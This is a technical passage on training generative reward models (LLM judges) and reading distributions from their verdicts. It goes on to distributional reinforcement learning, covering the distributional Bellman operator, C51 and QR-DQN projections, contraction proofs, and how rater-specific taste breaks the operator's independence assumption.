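The ordinal model from the previous section gets its rating from the probabilities that a language model's output layer assigns to nine digits. A generative reward model, or judge, uses the same layer to write its whole judgement, including any reasoning, which often runs to several hundred tokens.

A generative reward model's verdicts form two distributions. The first is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible verdicts before it outputs one. The second appears when the model judges the same response repeatedly, because its reasoning may change and lead to a different verdict. Most training methods reward agreement with a single recorded winner, so they don't push either distribution to match the spread of opinion among people.

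### Input and output formats

A pointwise judge reads a prompt and one response, while a pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt. Either kind can give a verdict (Yes or No for one response, A or B for two) or a score, with or without reasoning first. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of one judge. One pairwise version gave a verdict, another gave each response a score, and a third did both. The fourth version was pointwise and gave scores from 0 to 10. The three pairwise versions performed about equally well.

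Pairwise judges have position bias, meaning their verdict can depend on which response comes first. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in PPE Correctness, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B judge changed its verdict on 44% of the pairs. A pointwise judge cannot have this problem because it sees one response at a time, but it can give both responses the same score, as the same Llama model did on 25% of the pairs.

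A pairwise judge also does not score responses individually. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Reward Models* that developers can compare each response with a fixed reference response and convert the probability p that it beats the reference into log(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this value is the difference between the two responses' scores.

### Training on verdicts and on filtered reasoning

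The simplest training method treats the verdict as the next word to predict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) used it for mathematics problems and other tasks with one right answer. The researchers showed the model a problem and a solution, asked whether the answer was correct, and trained it to reply Yes or No. The loss for a correct solution is −log P(Yes), and the score at inference is P(Yes). An ordinary classifier minimises the same kind of loss with a separate scoring layer. Because the model keeps its original output layer, the researchers could train it to write correct solutions at the same time.

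A judge that reasons before giving a verdict needs examples of reasoning to train on. Developers can have a language model write them and keep only those that end in the right verdict, but this filter is weak when there are only two possible verdicts, because a random guess is right half the time. Suppose the model reasons soundly to the right verdict on 40% of solutions and guesses on the rest. It is right on 70% of them, and 43% of the examples that pass the filter are lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues improved the examples by giving a reference solution to the model that wrote them, and left that solution out of the judge's training data.

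At inference, the judge generated 32 separate pieces of reasoning per solution, and the score was the average P(Yes) across them. A judge based on Gemma2-9B chose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. It also outperformed scalar verifiers choosing among the same solutions. In one case, a solution did not account for the word "each" in the question. The scalar verifier scored it 0.999, and the reasoning judge scored it 0.0015. The judge evaluated one solution at a time, so position bias did not arise.

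Mahan and colleagues applied the same training to preference pairs, where the loss is −log P(I | x, y₁, y₂) and I is the letter of the recorded winner. This loss does not require the verdict to stay the same when the responses swap positions. To train judges that reason, they used STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which repeats a cycle in which the judge writes reasoning and a verdict for each pair, the researchers discard the outputs with wrong verdicts, and the judge trains on the rest.

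These judges and a Bradley-Terry model all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 pairs about general tasks. The judge trained on verdicts alone and the Bradley-Terry model were each right on 73% to 74% of held-out pairs. On RewardBench, whose prompts come from other sources, that judge scored 78.9%, higher than the Bradley-Terry model. The judge trained on filtered reasoning was right on only 67.4% of held-out pairs, no better than the Llama model before this training, probably in part because the filter kept reasoning that reached the right verdict by luck. The filter also discards wrong verdicts, so the judge can't learn from them.

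Training the judge only on reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model, did not solve the problem and gave 62.6% accuracy on UltraFeedback. When the researchers used GPT-4's reasoning for the first round and the judge's own for the next two, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 71.7%. They suspect that a small judge learns poorly from reasoning it would not have written itself.

### Preference optimisation between good and bad judgements

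Direct preference optimisation makes use of the wrong verdicts. In the earlier account of the method, the chosen and rejected texts were responses to a user. Here they are two judgements of the same pair, one that ended in the recorded winner and one that did not. Each judgement consists of reasoning z and a verdict I. Write Δ for the change in its log-probability since training began:

Δ = log(π(z, I | x, y₁, y₂) / π₀(z, I | x, y₁, y₂))

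The loss is −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where Δ⁺ is the change for the good judgement and Δ⁻ is the change for the bad one. Both changes are zero at first, so the loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47 when Δ⁺ is 2 and Δ⁻ is −3.

With this loss, the reasoning judge of Mahan and colleagues reached 73.9% on UltraFeedback, level with the Bradley-Terry model, and 81.9% on RewardBench. A second set of models, trained on mathematics, coding and logic, differed more:

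| Model | Held-out training tasks | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | about 94% | below 50% | poor |
| Judge, verdicts only | about 94% | 70.8% | poor |
| Judge, untrained, with reasoning | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Judge, preference optimisation | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

The scalar model was the better choice for data like its training data, but the reasoning judge was far better on unfamiliar problems. The reasoning judge also used much more computation, because each of its results is a majority vote over 32 judgements. On the general tasks, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, more than the reasoning judge's 3-point lead over the judge trained on verdicts alone.

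### Reinforcement learning with a correct verdict as the reward

In the third approach, the judge learns by trial and error. Developers let it write several judgements of the same pair, reward those that choose the recorded winner, and make them more likely. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

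If six of eight judgements are right, and right judgements get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgement then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 this way on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, without human votes. For 17,000 prompts from real users, a language model slightly altered the instruction and answered the altered version, which produced a worse response to the original prompt. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. The researchers therefore knew which response in each pair was better.

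To reduce position bias, J1 trains its pairwise judge with both orders of every pair in the same batch. The 8B judge still reversed its verdict on about 37% of PPE Correctness pairs when the order changed, nearly as often as without this step. Adding a consistency reward, given only if the judge was right in both orders, lowered the figure to 29% but reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points. The paper's main results come from the version without this reward. The pointwise J1 did better than both pairwise versions. It learned from the same pairs, earning a reward if it scored the better response higher. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, with 9.4% ties, while the pairwise judge with the consistency reward was right in both orders on 43.9%.

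DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), is a pointwise judge that can score one response or several. For each prompt, it writes its own principles, such as accuracy or brevity, and then critiques the response against them. Its developers sample many sets of principles and critiques in parallel and combine the scores by voting. A second model, the meta reward model, improves on plain voting. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek-GRM was trained with ordinary fine-tuning on 1.27 million examples of judging, then with reinforcement learning on 237,000 pairs.

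The table compares overall scores on PPE. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs as J1 but with two rounds of direct preference optimisation.

| Reward model | Size | Type | Preference pairs | PPE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM | 8B | scalar | 1,000,000 | 60.9 |
| EvalPlanner | 8B | generative | 22,000 | 54.1 |
| J1 | 8B | generative | 22,000 | 59.8 |
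| J1, 32 votes | 8B | generative | 22,000 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM | 27B | scalar | 237,000 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 27B | generative | 237,000 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with meta model | 27B | generative | 237,000 | 65.2 |
| EvalPlanner | 70B | generative | 22,000 | 67.9 |
| J1 | 70B | generative | 22,000 | 69.6 |

On the same data, reinforcement learning beat preference optimisation by 5.7 points for the small judge and 1.7 for the large one. Generative judges compared less favourably with scalar models. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model scored 5.3 points higher than its generative judge, which had the same size and number of training pairs. Using 32 votes with the meta model closed only 3 points of that gap. At 8 billion parameters, J1 roughly matched ArmoRM with far less preference data. The largest J1 beat every scalar model in the comparison, but none of those had more than 27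 billion parameters.

*RM-R1* (2025) combines two of these methods. It first trains judges to imitate high-quality synthetic reasoning, then trains them with reinforcement learning on preference data. The resulting models outperformed larger ones by up to 4.9% on average, but this comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training data.

### A more accurate judge may train a worse policy

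*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) tested these methods on creative writing, where no program can check the answer. In each pair of Reddit stories, the researchers took the one with more votes as the winner. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge, the Gold evaluator, on these pairs and used its verdicts to label the training data for smaller judges. The Gold evaluator agreed with the Reddit ordering on 79% of held-out pairs.

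How often a 4B judge agreed with Gold depended on how it was trained. The untrained version agreed on 60.0% of pairs, and the version trained on filtered reasoning agreed on only 60.7%. Imitating a 32B model's reasoning gave 64.7%, and GRPO gave 83.2%. Mahan and colleagues had also found a weak result for filtered reasoning two years earlier.

The researchers also gave correct judgements a bonus if most judgements of the pair were right in both orders, but this had practically no effect on training. The bonus raised the reward for every correct judgement in a group from 1 to 2. In the example of eight judgements, this doubles the mean to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87, so the advantages remain +0.58 and −1.73. To affect training, a consistency reward therefore has to change the rewards within a group relative to each other, or change which groups contribute.

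At every size from 0.6B to 14B, judges that reasoned and were trained with GRPO agreed with Gold more often than judges that gave only a verdict and were trained on next-token prediction. When Raychev and colleagues used both kinds to train policies, the ranking mostly reversed. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, a judge compared them in both orders, and the policy was trained on the preferred story unless the two verdicts cancelled out. In seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons.

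Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make it less useful. One version that agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. During policy training, a judge evaluates the policy's own stories, and its accuracy on human-written stories doesn't show how well it does that.

However, the reversal depends on Gold, which is a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the best policies, it preferred the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with no difference. The two kinds of judge differed in their training loss as well as in whether they reasoned. The study is good evidence that benchmark accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge for policy training, but weaker evidence that reasoning is harmful.

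### Reading a distribution from verdict probabilities

All the policies in that study learned from single verdicts, without the probabilities behind them. Suppose a pointwise judge assigns these probabilities to the scores from 1 to 5:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Suppose a generative reward model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 to the scores from 1 to 5 for a response. The mean score is 3.7 and the standard deviation is 1.1. Always choosing the most probable token returns the mode, 4, and discards the rest of the distribution. Another response with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.40 on the scores from 2 to 5 would also get a 4, though its mean is 4.2.

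In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean and the mode of the judgment distribution for four judges that they did not train further. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives the accuracy of pointwise judges that scored responses from 1 to 9.

| Judge and benchmark | No reasoning, mode | No reasoning, mean | Reasoning, mode | Reasoning, mean |
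| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |

Ties explain nearly all of the difference. Without reasoning, the Llama judge gave both responses the same most probable score on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and each tie counts as half right. The mean score picked the better response on 69% of those pairs. Using the mean on these pairs therefore adds about 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained. On the other pairs, the mean and the most probable score were about equally accurate.

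The judge's distribution helped mainly by supplying a finer scalar score. Wang and colleagues also tried scores that use the distribution's spread. Subtracting a measure of downside risk from the mean raised the Llama judge's RewardBench accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9%, a much smaller gain than replacing the mode with the mean produced.

Probabilities also help with position bias. Suppose a pairwise judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other, but the average probability of 65% favours A. Wang and colleagues had a Llama judge reason and then choose between A, B and a tie. Combining the verdicts from the two orders gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

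The shape of such a distribution can be misleading. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 99, its distributions had many peaks, largely because it gives round numbers more probability. In one test, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each and their neighbours 0.002. On a scale from 1 to 9, its distributions almost always had a single peak, so they could not represent people split between a low score and a high one.

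### Averaging and voting over several judgements

If a judge reasons first, the verdict probabilities depend on what it has just written. After a paragraph that ends by calling A the better response, the token A is nearly certain. The overall probability of a verdict is an average over the reasoning the judge could have written:

P(I | x, y₁, y₂) = E_z[P(I | x, y₁, y₂, z)]

Developers estimate this average by running the judge several times. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of Yes over the runs, although they call this majority voting. An actual majority vote would count only whether each run favours Yes or No. If three runs give P(Yes) values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average of 0.57 favours Yes, but No wins the vote by two to one.

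The number of runs limits how precisely developers can measure the spread. If 24 of 32 runs choose A, the estimated probability of A is 75%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If six of eight do, the estimate is the same but the standard error is about 15 points. A majority vote discards this estimate because it returns A whether A received 17 of 32 votes or all of them.

Voting over repeated runs improves accuracy only modestly. With 32 votes, the PPE score of J1's 8B judge rose from 59.8 to 61.3. If the judge had a 60% chance of being right on every pair, independently in each run, 32 votes would raise its accuracy to about 87%. Raychev and colleagues also found modest gains from voting over 5 or 16 runs. The judges must be repeating the same mistakes across runs, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

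A split between runs is more informative. Zhang and colleagues' judge, trained only on easier problems, gave a flawed algebra solution an average score of 0.438 over 32 runs, while a scalar verifier gave it 0.827. The solution was wrong, so the judge's near-even score reflects model uncertainty about harder mathematics rather than disagreement among people.

### Whether written reasoning narrows the distribution

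Wang and colleagues rescaled scores to between 0 and 1 and measured the average standard deviation of the verdict distributions. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict lowered this average in every case they report. For pointwise scores on RewardBench, it fell from 0.103 to 0.039 with GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 with Llama. When GPT-4o chose directly between two responses, it fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

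This narrowing often reduced accuracy. When judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved the result in 30 of 40 cases. For pointwise scores on RewardBench, leaving it out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. But small judges relied heavily on reasoning when they had to name the better of two responses without scoring them, and one of them fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without it.

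But the experiment used only one explanation per judgement, which the model wrote by always choosing the most probable next token. Suppose a judge is equally likely to write an explanation that leads to a score of 2 with certainty or one that leads to a score of 5 with certainty. The standard deviation after any one explanation is 0, but over all explanations it is 1.5. Wang and colleagues showed that a single explanation makes the final token more certain. They did not average over many explanations, so their results don't show how much of the lost spread would return across repeated runs.

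Reasoning could also make position bias worse. In pairwise judgements on both benchmarks, the average squared difference between the verdicts for the two response orders was smaller without reasoning. An explanation that starts from a slight preference for the first response can turn that preference into a confident verdict.

### The judge's spread and human disagreement

MT-Bench and HelpSteer2 contain several human judgements of the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could test whether model judges were less certain where people disagreed. On MT-Bench, the rank correlation between the standard deviation of the judge's verdict distribution and that of the human judgements was 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o. For Llama, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the judge scored responses and about zero when it chose directly between them.

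On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but zero for complexity and verbosity. Differing tastes in length were a common cause of split votes in the HelpSteer2 sample described earlier, so the judge's spread doesn't capture an important kind of disagreement. GPT-4o's full distribution was still somewhat closer to the human ratings than its mean or mode. For helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the full distribution's average distance from the human ratings was 0.188, compared with 0.221 for the mean and 0.218 for the mode. On MT-Bench, the full distribution offered little or no improvement.

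Nobody had trained these judges to predict disagreement. The training methods in this section would probably not have helped, as a pair on which 75% of raters prefer A shows. Let q be the probability that the judge chooses A. If the training label is a randomly chosen rater's vote, the expected reward for a correct verdict is

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

The expected reward increases linearly with q, the probability that the judge chooses A, so it is highest at q = 1. If 75% of raters prefer A, a judge that always chooses A gets an average reward of 0.75, while one that matches the raters by choosing A 75% of the time gets only 0.625. Reinforcement learning with this reward therefore favours certainty even when the labels accurately reflect the raters' disagreement.

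Filtered reasoning has a similar effect. Suppose 75% of votes favour A, the judge chooses A with probability q, and developers keep each judgement that agrees with a randomly chosen vote. They keep A verdicts in proportion to 0.75q and B verdicts in proportion to 0.25(1 − q). If the judge learns to reproduce what they kept, each round multiplies the odds of A by 3. A judge that starts at 50% matches the vote share of 75% after one round, but moves to 90% and 96% in the next two.

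Next-token training on verdicts alone behaves differently. Its expected loss is the soft-label loss from Bradley-Terry training, a log loss that is smallest at q = 0.75. A loss or reward whose best value is at the true probability is called a proper scoring rule, and the squared error (q − v)² is another, where v is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. With the squared error, q = 1 gives an average loss of 0.25 and q = 0.75 gives 0.19. A proper rule is not enough if the data contain only the majority's choice, since that choice is always A for this pair:

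| Training label | Reward for a correct verdict | Log loss or squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority choice | always A | always A |
| Individual votes or vote shares | always A | A with probability 0.75 |

Training matches a judge's probabilities to human disagreement only if it combines a proper scoring rule with individual votes or vote shares. For judges that don't reason, this requires only soft labels in the usual next-token loss. A judge that reasons could state its estimate of the vote share as a number q and receive a reinforcement learning reward of 1 − (q − v)², where v is the observed vote or vote share. Because the reward would depend on the stated number, the judge could express uncertainty even if every run gave the same answer.

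Some developers have trained models on distributions of judgements. Wang and colleagues cite Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2024) for training judges to express distributional judgements, and two studies in which a student model learned from another judge's verdict probabilities. Those probabilities carry more information than the verdicts alone, but they train the student to match the teacher rather than people's votes. If the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one verdict for a response that divides raters, the student learns to do the same.

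## The distributional Bellman operator

The reward models described so far score one finished response. Some tasks take several steps, such as a conversation or a proof written line by line, and a reward can arrive after each step. The policy should then maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of these rewards. To learn the distribution of the return, developers can use the distributional Bellman operator, which combines the reward distribution of one step with the return distribution of everything that follows. The result is correct only if the randomness at each step is independent of the randomness at earlier steps, and rewards learned from people often don't meet this condition.

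### From expected returns to return distributions

Reinforcement learning describes such a task with states and actions. For a language model, the state s is the prompt and the text so far, and an action a is the next token or a longer step, such as one line of a proof. The action earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to a next state s′, in which the policy chooses an action a′. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The ordinary Bellman equation relates it to the expected return one step later:

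Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a)] + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here γ is the discount factor. A learning algorithm can start from any guess for Q, compute the right-hand side for every state and action, and use the results as the next guess. Each such update is called a backup.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, drop the averages and work with the random return Z(s, a), whose mean is Q(s, a):

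Z(s, a) =_D R(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′)

The symbol =_D means that both sides have the same distribution, although individual draws from the two sides may differ. The equation has been known since the 1970s, but earlier researchers mostly used it for special purposes such as avoiding risk.

Three things on the right-hand side are random. The reward R varies if, for example, raters score the same step differently. The next state and action vary because the policy samples its words and, in a conversation, because the user's reply is unpredictable. The return Z(s′, a′) contains all the randomness after that. Bellemare and colleagues assume the three are independent.

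Suppose the reward is −1 or 1, the next return is 0 or 4, all four combinations are equally likely, and γ is 0.5. One backup gives:

| Reward | Next return | Discounted next return | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The new return is −1, 1 or 3 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Its mean is 1, which the ordinary equation also gives (0 + 0.5 × 2). Its variance is 2, made up of 1 from the reward and 0.5² × 4 = 1 from the next return. The variances add only because the reward and the next return are independent.

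### Why repeated backups converge

To prove that backups lead to the true return distribution, Bellemare and colleagues measure how far apart two distributions F and G are with the Wasserstein distance:

d_p(F, G) = min (E|U − V|^p)^(1/p)

Here U has distribution F, V has distribution G, and p is at least 1. The minimum is over all couplings, which are ways of drawing U and V together. On a number line, the best coupling pairs equal quantiles. If one guess at the next return is "0 or 4, equally likely" and another is "always 2", the two draws always differ by 2, so the distance is 2. After one backup, each guess has four equally likely values: −1, 1, 1, 3 for the first and 0, 0, 2, 2 for the second. Paired in order, these values always differ by 1, so the distance has halved, as γ = 0.5 would suggest.

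The general proof uses the same idea. Take two guesses Z₁ and Z₂, and let D be the largest distance between them over all states and actions. For each next pair (s′, a′), draw U from Z₁(s′, a′) and V from Z₂(s′, a′) using the best coupling. Then compute both backups with the same reward and the same next pair. The shared reward cancels:

(R + γU) − (R + γV) = γ(U − V)

For every next pair, the average of |U − V|^p is at most D^p, so the two backups are at most γD apart under this coupling. Their Wasserstein distance is the minimum over all couplings, so it is also at most γD. Each backup therefore multiplies the largest distance by at most γ, a property known as γ-contraction.

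Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeated backups converge to the policy's true return distribution for each state and action, whatever the first guess was. Ten backups reduce the error by a factor of about 1,000 when γ = 0.5, but halving the error takes about 69 backups when γ = 0.99. The proof does not cover the undiscounted case, but H backups still give the exact distribution if every episode ends within H steps.

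The choice of distance matters. Total variation measures how much probability two distributions fail to share, so it is 1 between a distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1. Halving both values gives 0 and 0.5, but the distance is still 1 because the distributions still don't overlap.

### When the operator also chooses the action

The proof uses the same next action for both guesses, but an operator that takes the action with the highest estimated mean may choose different actions for two guesses that are almost the same.

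Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two states, the first of which always leads to the second. In the second state, a safe action earns 0, and a risky action earns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average by a small margin, set here to 0.01. Suppose the current guess is right everywhere except that it puts the risky action at 0.99 or −1.01, a distance of 0.02 from the truth. The operator then selects the safe action, so its undiscounted backup gives the first state a return of 0. The true return there is 1.01 or −0.99, so the distance has grown to 1.

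The means, by contrast, converge to the best achievable values, because each backup shrinks the largest error in the means by a factor of γ. In the example, the error in the first state's mean is only 0.01. The distributions also converge if only one policy is optimal, to that policy's return distribution, but they may never converge if several policies are optimal. If the two actions in the example had exactly equal means, a rule that broke ties based on the current guess could alternate between them forever, and the first state's variance would then alternate between 0 and 1.

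Such ties also occur in preference data, as in the earlier example where everyone rates one response 3 and raters split between 1 and 5 on another. Maximising the mean does not determine which response to write, so there is no single optimal return distribution to learn.

A penalty for leaving a reference policy, like the KL penalty in RLHF, removes the ambiguity. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that exactly one policy is optimal for any penalty weight τ above zero. The penalty shifts the estimated action values by an amount roughly proportional to τ, but the policy divides those values by τ before exponentiating them, so the shift may still affect the policy as τ shrinks to zero. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues solve this by computing the values with a smaller weight σ, acting with τ, and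 making σ shrink faster than τ.

Under their conditions, the policy then converges to the reference policy restricted to the best actions. If the reference policy produces the uncontroversial response 70% of the time and the divisive one 30% of the time, the limiting policy keeps those proportions. The return distribution assigns 70% probability to a return of 3 and 15% each to returns of 1 and 5. This distribution is well defined, but it depends on the reference policy as much as on the rewards.

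### Projecting onto fixed scores

Exact backups soon become impractical. If two rewards are possible at each step, the number of possible returns can double with every backup and exceed a million after 20. A neural network with a fixed number of outputs cannot represent them all, so after each backup the algorithm has to replace the result with a similar distribution that the network can represent, a step called projection.

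C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues tested on Atari games, is a categorical model with 51 evenly spaced scores from −10 to 10. When a backup produces a value y between neighbouring scores z and z′, the projection assigns a share (z′ − y) / (z′ − z) of y's probability to the lower score z and the rest to z′, so the nearer score receives more.

On a grid of −2, 0, 2 and 4, every value in the example lies halfway between two scores:

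| Value before projection | Probability | to −2 | to 0 | to 2 | to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | ¼ | ⅛ | ⅛ | | |
| 1 | ½ | | ¼ | ¼ | |
| 3 | ¼ | | | ⅛ | ⅛ |
| Total | 1 | ⅛ | ⅜ | ⅜ | ⅛ |

The mean is still 1, but the variance has risen from 2 to 3. Splitting a value y adds a variance of (y − z)(z′ − y), which is 1 × 1 here. The projection preserves the mean as long as no value falls outside the grid. It moves any value that does to the nearest end score.

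This extra variance accumulates over repeated backups. With a grid spacing of Δ, each backup adds at most (Δ/2)², and the total can reach (Δ/2)² / (1 − γ²). For C51's spacing of 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the total can reach about 2, a standard deviation of 1.4, even if nothing in the task is random. The Atari experiments are consistent with this calculation. The games were deterministic, but C51's predicted distributions were often close to Gaussian, and Bellemare and colleagues suspected the grid was the cause. A wide predicted return distribution is therefore weak evidence of real variation unless the grid is fine.

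### Projecting onto quantiles

QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017), represents a return by N adjustable values, each with a fixed probability of 1/N. The values are the quantiles at the midpoints of N equal probability intervals. For N = 3, these are the ⅙-, ½- and ⅚-quantiles. In the example, the cumulative probability is ¼ at −1, ¾ at 1 and 1 at 3, so the three quantiles are −1, 1 and 3.

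Each now has a probability of ⅓. The mean is still 1, and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 8/3, or about 2.7. These quantiles minimise the 1-Wasserstein distance to the exact result. The network learns them with the pinball loss, because minimising the Wasserstein distance on random samples would bias the estimates. Lhéritier and Bondoux (2022) prove in *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the Cramér distance, explained below, selects the same quantiles. Fixing the probabilities instead of the scores therefore matters more here than which of the two distances is used.

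The projection preserved the mean only because the example is symmetric. Suppose a return is 0 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The ⅙-quantile is already 0, so all three quantiles are 0, and the projection removes the rare −10 outcome. The mean changes from −1 to 0 and the variance from 9 to 0. C51 would keep that outcome because its grid includes −10. More quantiles would also help, but N equally weighted values can miss any outcome with a probability below 1/(2N).

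### Which distance each projected operator shrinks

A projection can push two distributions apart, so developers have to prove convergence again for the backup and projection together.

For C51, the right measure is the Cramér distance, the square root of ∫(F(t) − G(t))² dt, where F and G are the two cumulative distribution functions. Discounting squeezes both curves horizontally by a factor of γ, which multiplies the integral by γ and the distance by √γ. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) shows that the projection never increases this distance, because it acts as an orthogonal projection onto the set of distributions on the grid. The combined operator is therefore a √γ-contraction. It is also a contraction in the 1-Wasserstein distance, but generally not in the p-Wasserstein distance for p greater than 1.

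For QR-DQN, the right measure is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the largest gap between two distributions at any quantile level. Dabney and colleagues prove that the combined operator is a γ-contraction in this distance, and they show with an example why an average gap would not work. Suppose a state leads to one next state two thirds of the time and to another one third of the time:

| | Guess 1 | Guess 2 | Average gap | Largest gap |
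| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First next state | 0 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second next state | 3 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After mixing and projecting onto two quantiles | 0 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 1 | 1 |

Without discounting or rewards, the average gap doubles because the projection happens to select the values on which the guesses differ. The largest gap does not increase.

| Operator for a fixed policy | Variance in the example | Distance that shrinks | Factor per backup |
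| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 2 | p-Wasserstein, every p ≥ 1 | γ |
| With C51's projection | 3 | Cramér | √γ |
| With QR-DQN's projection | 8/3 | ∞-Wasserstein | γ |

C51 may converge to an inaccurate limit. Rowland and colleagues bound the squared Cramér distance between this limit and the true return distribution by Δ / (1 − γ), where Δ is the grid spacing, provided that all returns lie within the grid. With a spacing of 0.4, the bound is 0.8 for γ = 0.5 and 40 for γ = 0.99. The second bound is uninformative because the squared distance between two distributions on [−10, 10] cannot exceed 20.

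Keeping the mean also helps when the algorithm chooses actions. Rowland and colleagues prove that a version of C51 finds the optimal policy if only one exists, and their proof relies on the projection leaving every mean unchanged. The proof covers small problems in which the algorithm stores a separate distribution for every state and action, and it assumes a simpler update than C51's.

### Rewards that depend on the same rater

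All of these results assume that the reward at one step is independent of later rewards, given the next state and action. This assumption is reasonable for dice rolls but much less so for human preferences, because the hidden context behind a judgement often lasts for the whole episode.

Suppose a conversation has two steps, with no discounting, and a rater's taste is equally likely to add +1 or −1 to the reward at each step. If a new rater judges each step, the total is −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its variance is 2. If one rater judges both steps with the same taste, the total is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its variance is 4. Over ten steps, the variance is 10 with new raters and 100 with the same rater. The distributional Bellman operator always gives the smaller variance, because the reward distribution for a single step does not identify the taste that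 produced the reward.

The operator can also overstate the variance. In the earlier example from Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, each step is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the sequence A, B is worth 2 to one group and 0 to the other, while B, C is worth 1 to everyone. The operator gives both sequences the same distribution, with ¼ on 0, ½ on 1 and ¼ on 2. This distribution has a variance of 0.5, but the true variance is 1 for A, B and 0 for B, C.

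The contraction proof still holds, so the backups converge at the same rate to a single return distribution, but it is the one that would result if every step had a new rater. Training that uses only the expected return is unaffected, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means whether or not the terms are independent. The error matters when developers want a low quantile, a variance or the probability of a very bad outcome.

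Bellemare and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the game Pong, where the exact timing of a reward depends on values inside the machine that the screen does not show. For several consecutive frames, C51 predicted two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received. The state did not include past rewards, so the network could not drop the first peak after the reward had arrived.

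### Adding the context to the state

The usual repair is to make the context part of the state. If z is the rater's taste, the equation becomes

Z(s, z, a) =_D R(s, z, a) + γ Z(s′, z, a′)

with the same z on both sides. Once z is fixed, the remaining noise may really be new at each step, and the contraction proof applies as before. Developers then average over z once, at the start of the episode. In the two-step conversation, one taste gives a return of 2 and the other gives −2, so mixing them equally produces the correct variance of 4.

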